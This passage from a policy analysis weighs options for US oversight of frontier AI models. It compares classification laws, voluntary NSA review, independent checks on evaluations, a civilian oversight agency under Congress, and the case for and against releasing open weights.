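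*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* goes much further and treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research even when the government did not fund it. Such a law could reach an unpublished training method, which no current classification rule does. But nuclear weapons research had a narrow purpose, while a better training method might improve medical software as well as cyberattacks. Employees without clearances, including most foreign researchers, would have to leave the project. The government would also face a First Amendment challenge if it barred a private company from publishing its own discovery, and the government's victory in the *Progressive* case is a weak precedent. The paper accepts that any classification scheme must conform to the law. Supporters of a classification law could limit it to a few methods with a clear military use, though officials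 would struggle to identify those methods in time.

The administration favors voluntary review. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the June order "a step in the right direction" but worried that it defined the models it covers too vaguely. The NSA's arrangement with cryptographers shows that voluntary review can last for years without becoming compulsory. But cryptographers could read the procedure, appeal to a committee with a majority of outside appointees, and publish even if the NSA objected. AI companies have no public right of appeal under the 2026 order, and the June export controls make refusing review look much riskier.

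Several groups want to keep the review but change how it works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. It proposes that independent research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, because these centers have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the qualifications for trusted partners. These checks would take up time in a review that lasts only 30 days. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* would keep technical details classified but make public the categories of dangerous capability and the standard of evidence.

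Others would rather have Congress decide. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models because the public can question such an agency more easily than it can question the NSA. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. The administration could object that a public process is too slow for a model that can already find serious flaws in banking or hospital software. A law could address this by allowing an immediate restriction and requiring officials to justify it within days.

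Supporters of more openness, including Nvidia head Jensen Huang, want American companies to release more weights. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes Huang as an open-source advocate. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* says the administration's 2025 plan also encouraged open models. The risk is that the Chinese military could download an American model as easily as a university could, and no later rule would get it back. For a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, supporters have a good answer, because China already has an equivalent and a restriction would mainly send customers to Moonshot. That answer does not work for a model several months ahead of China's.
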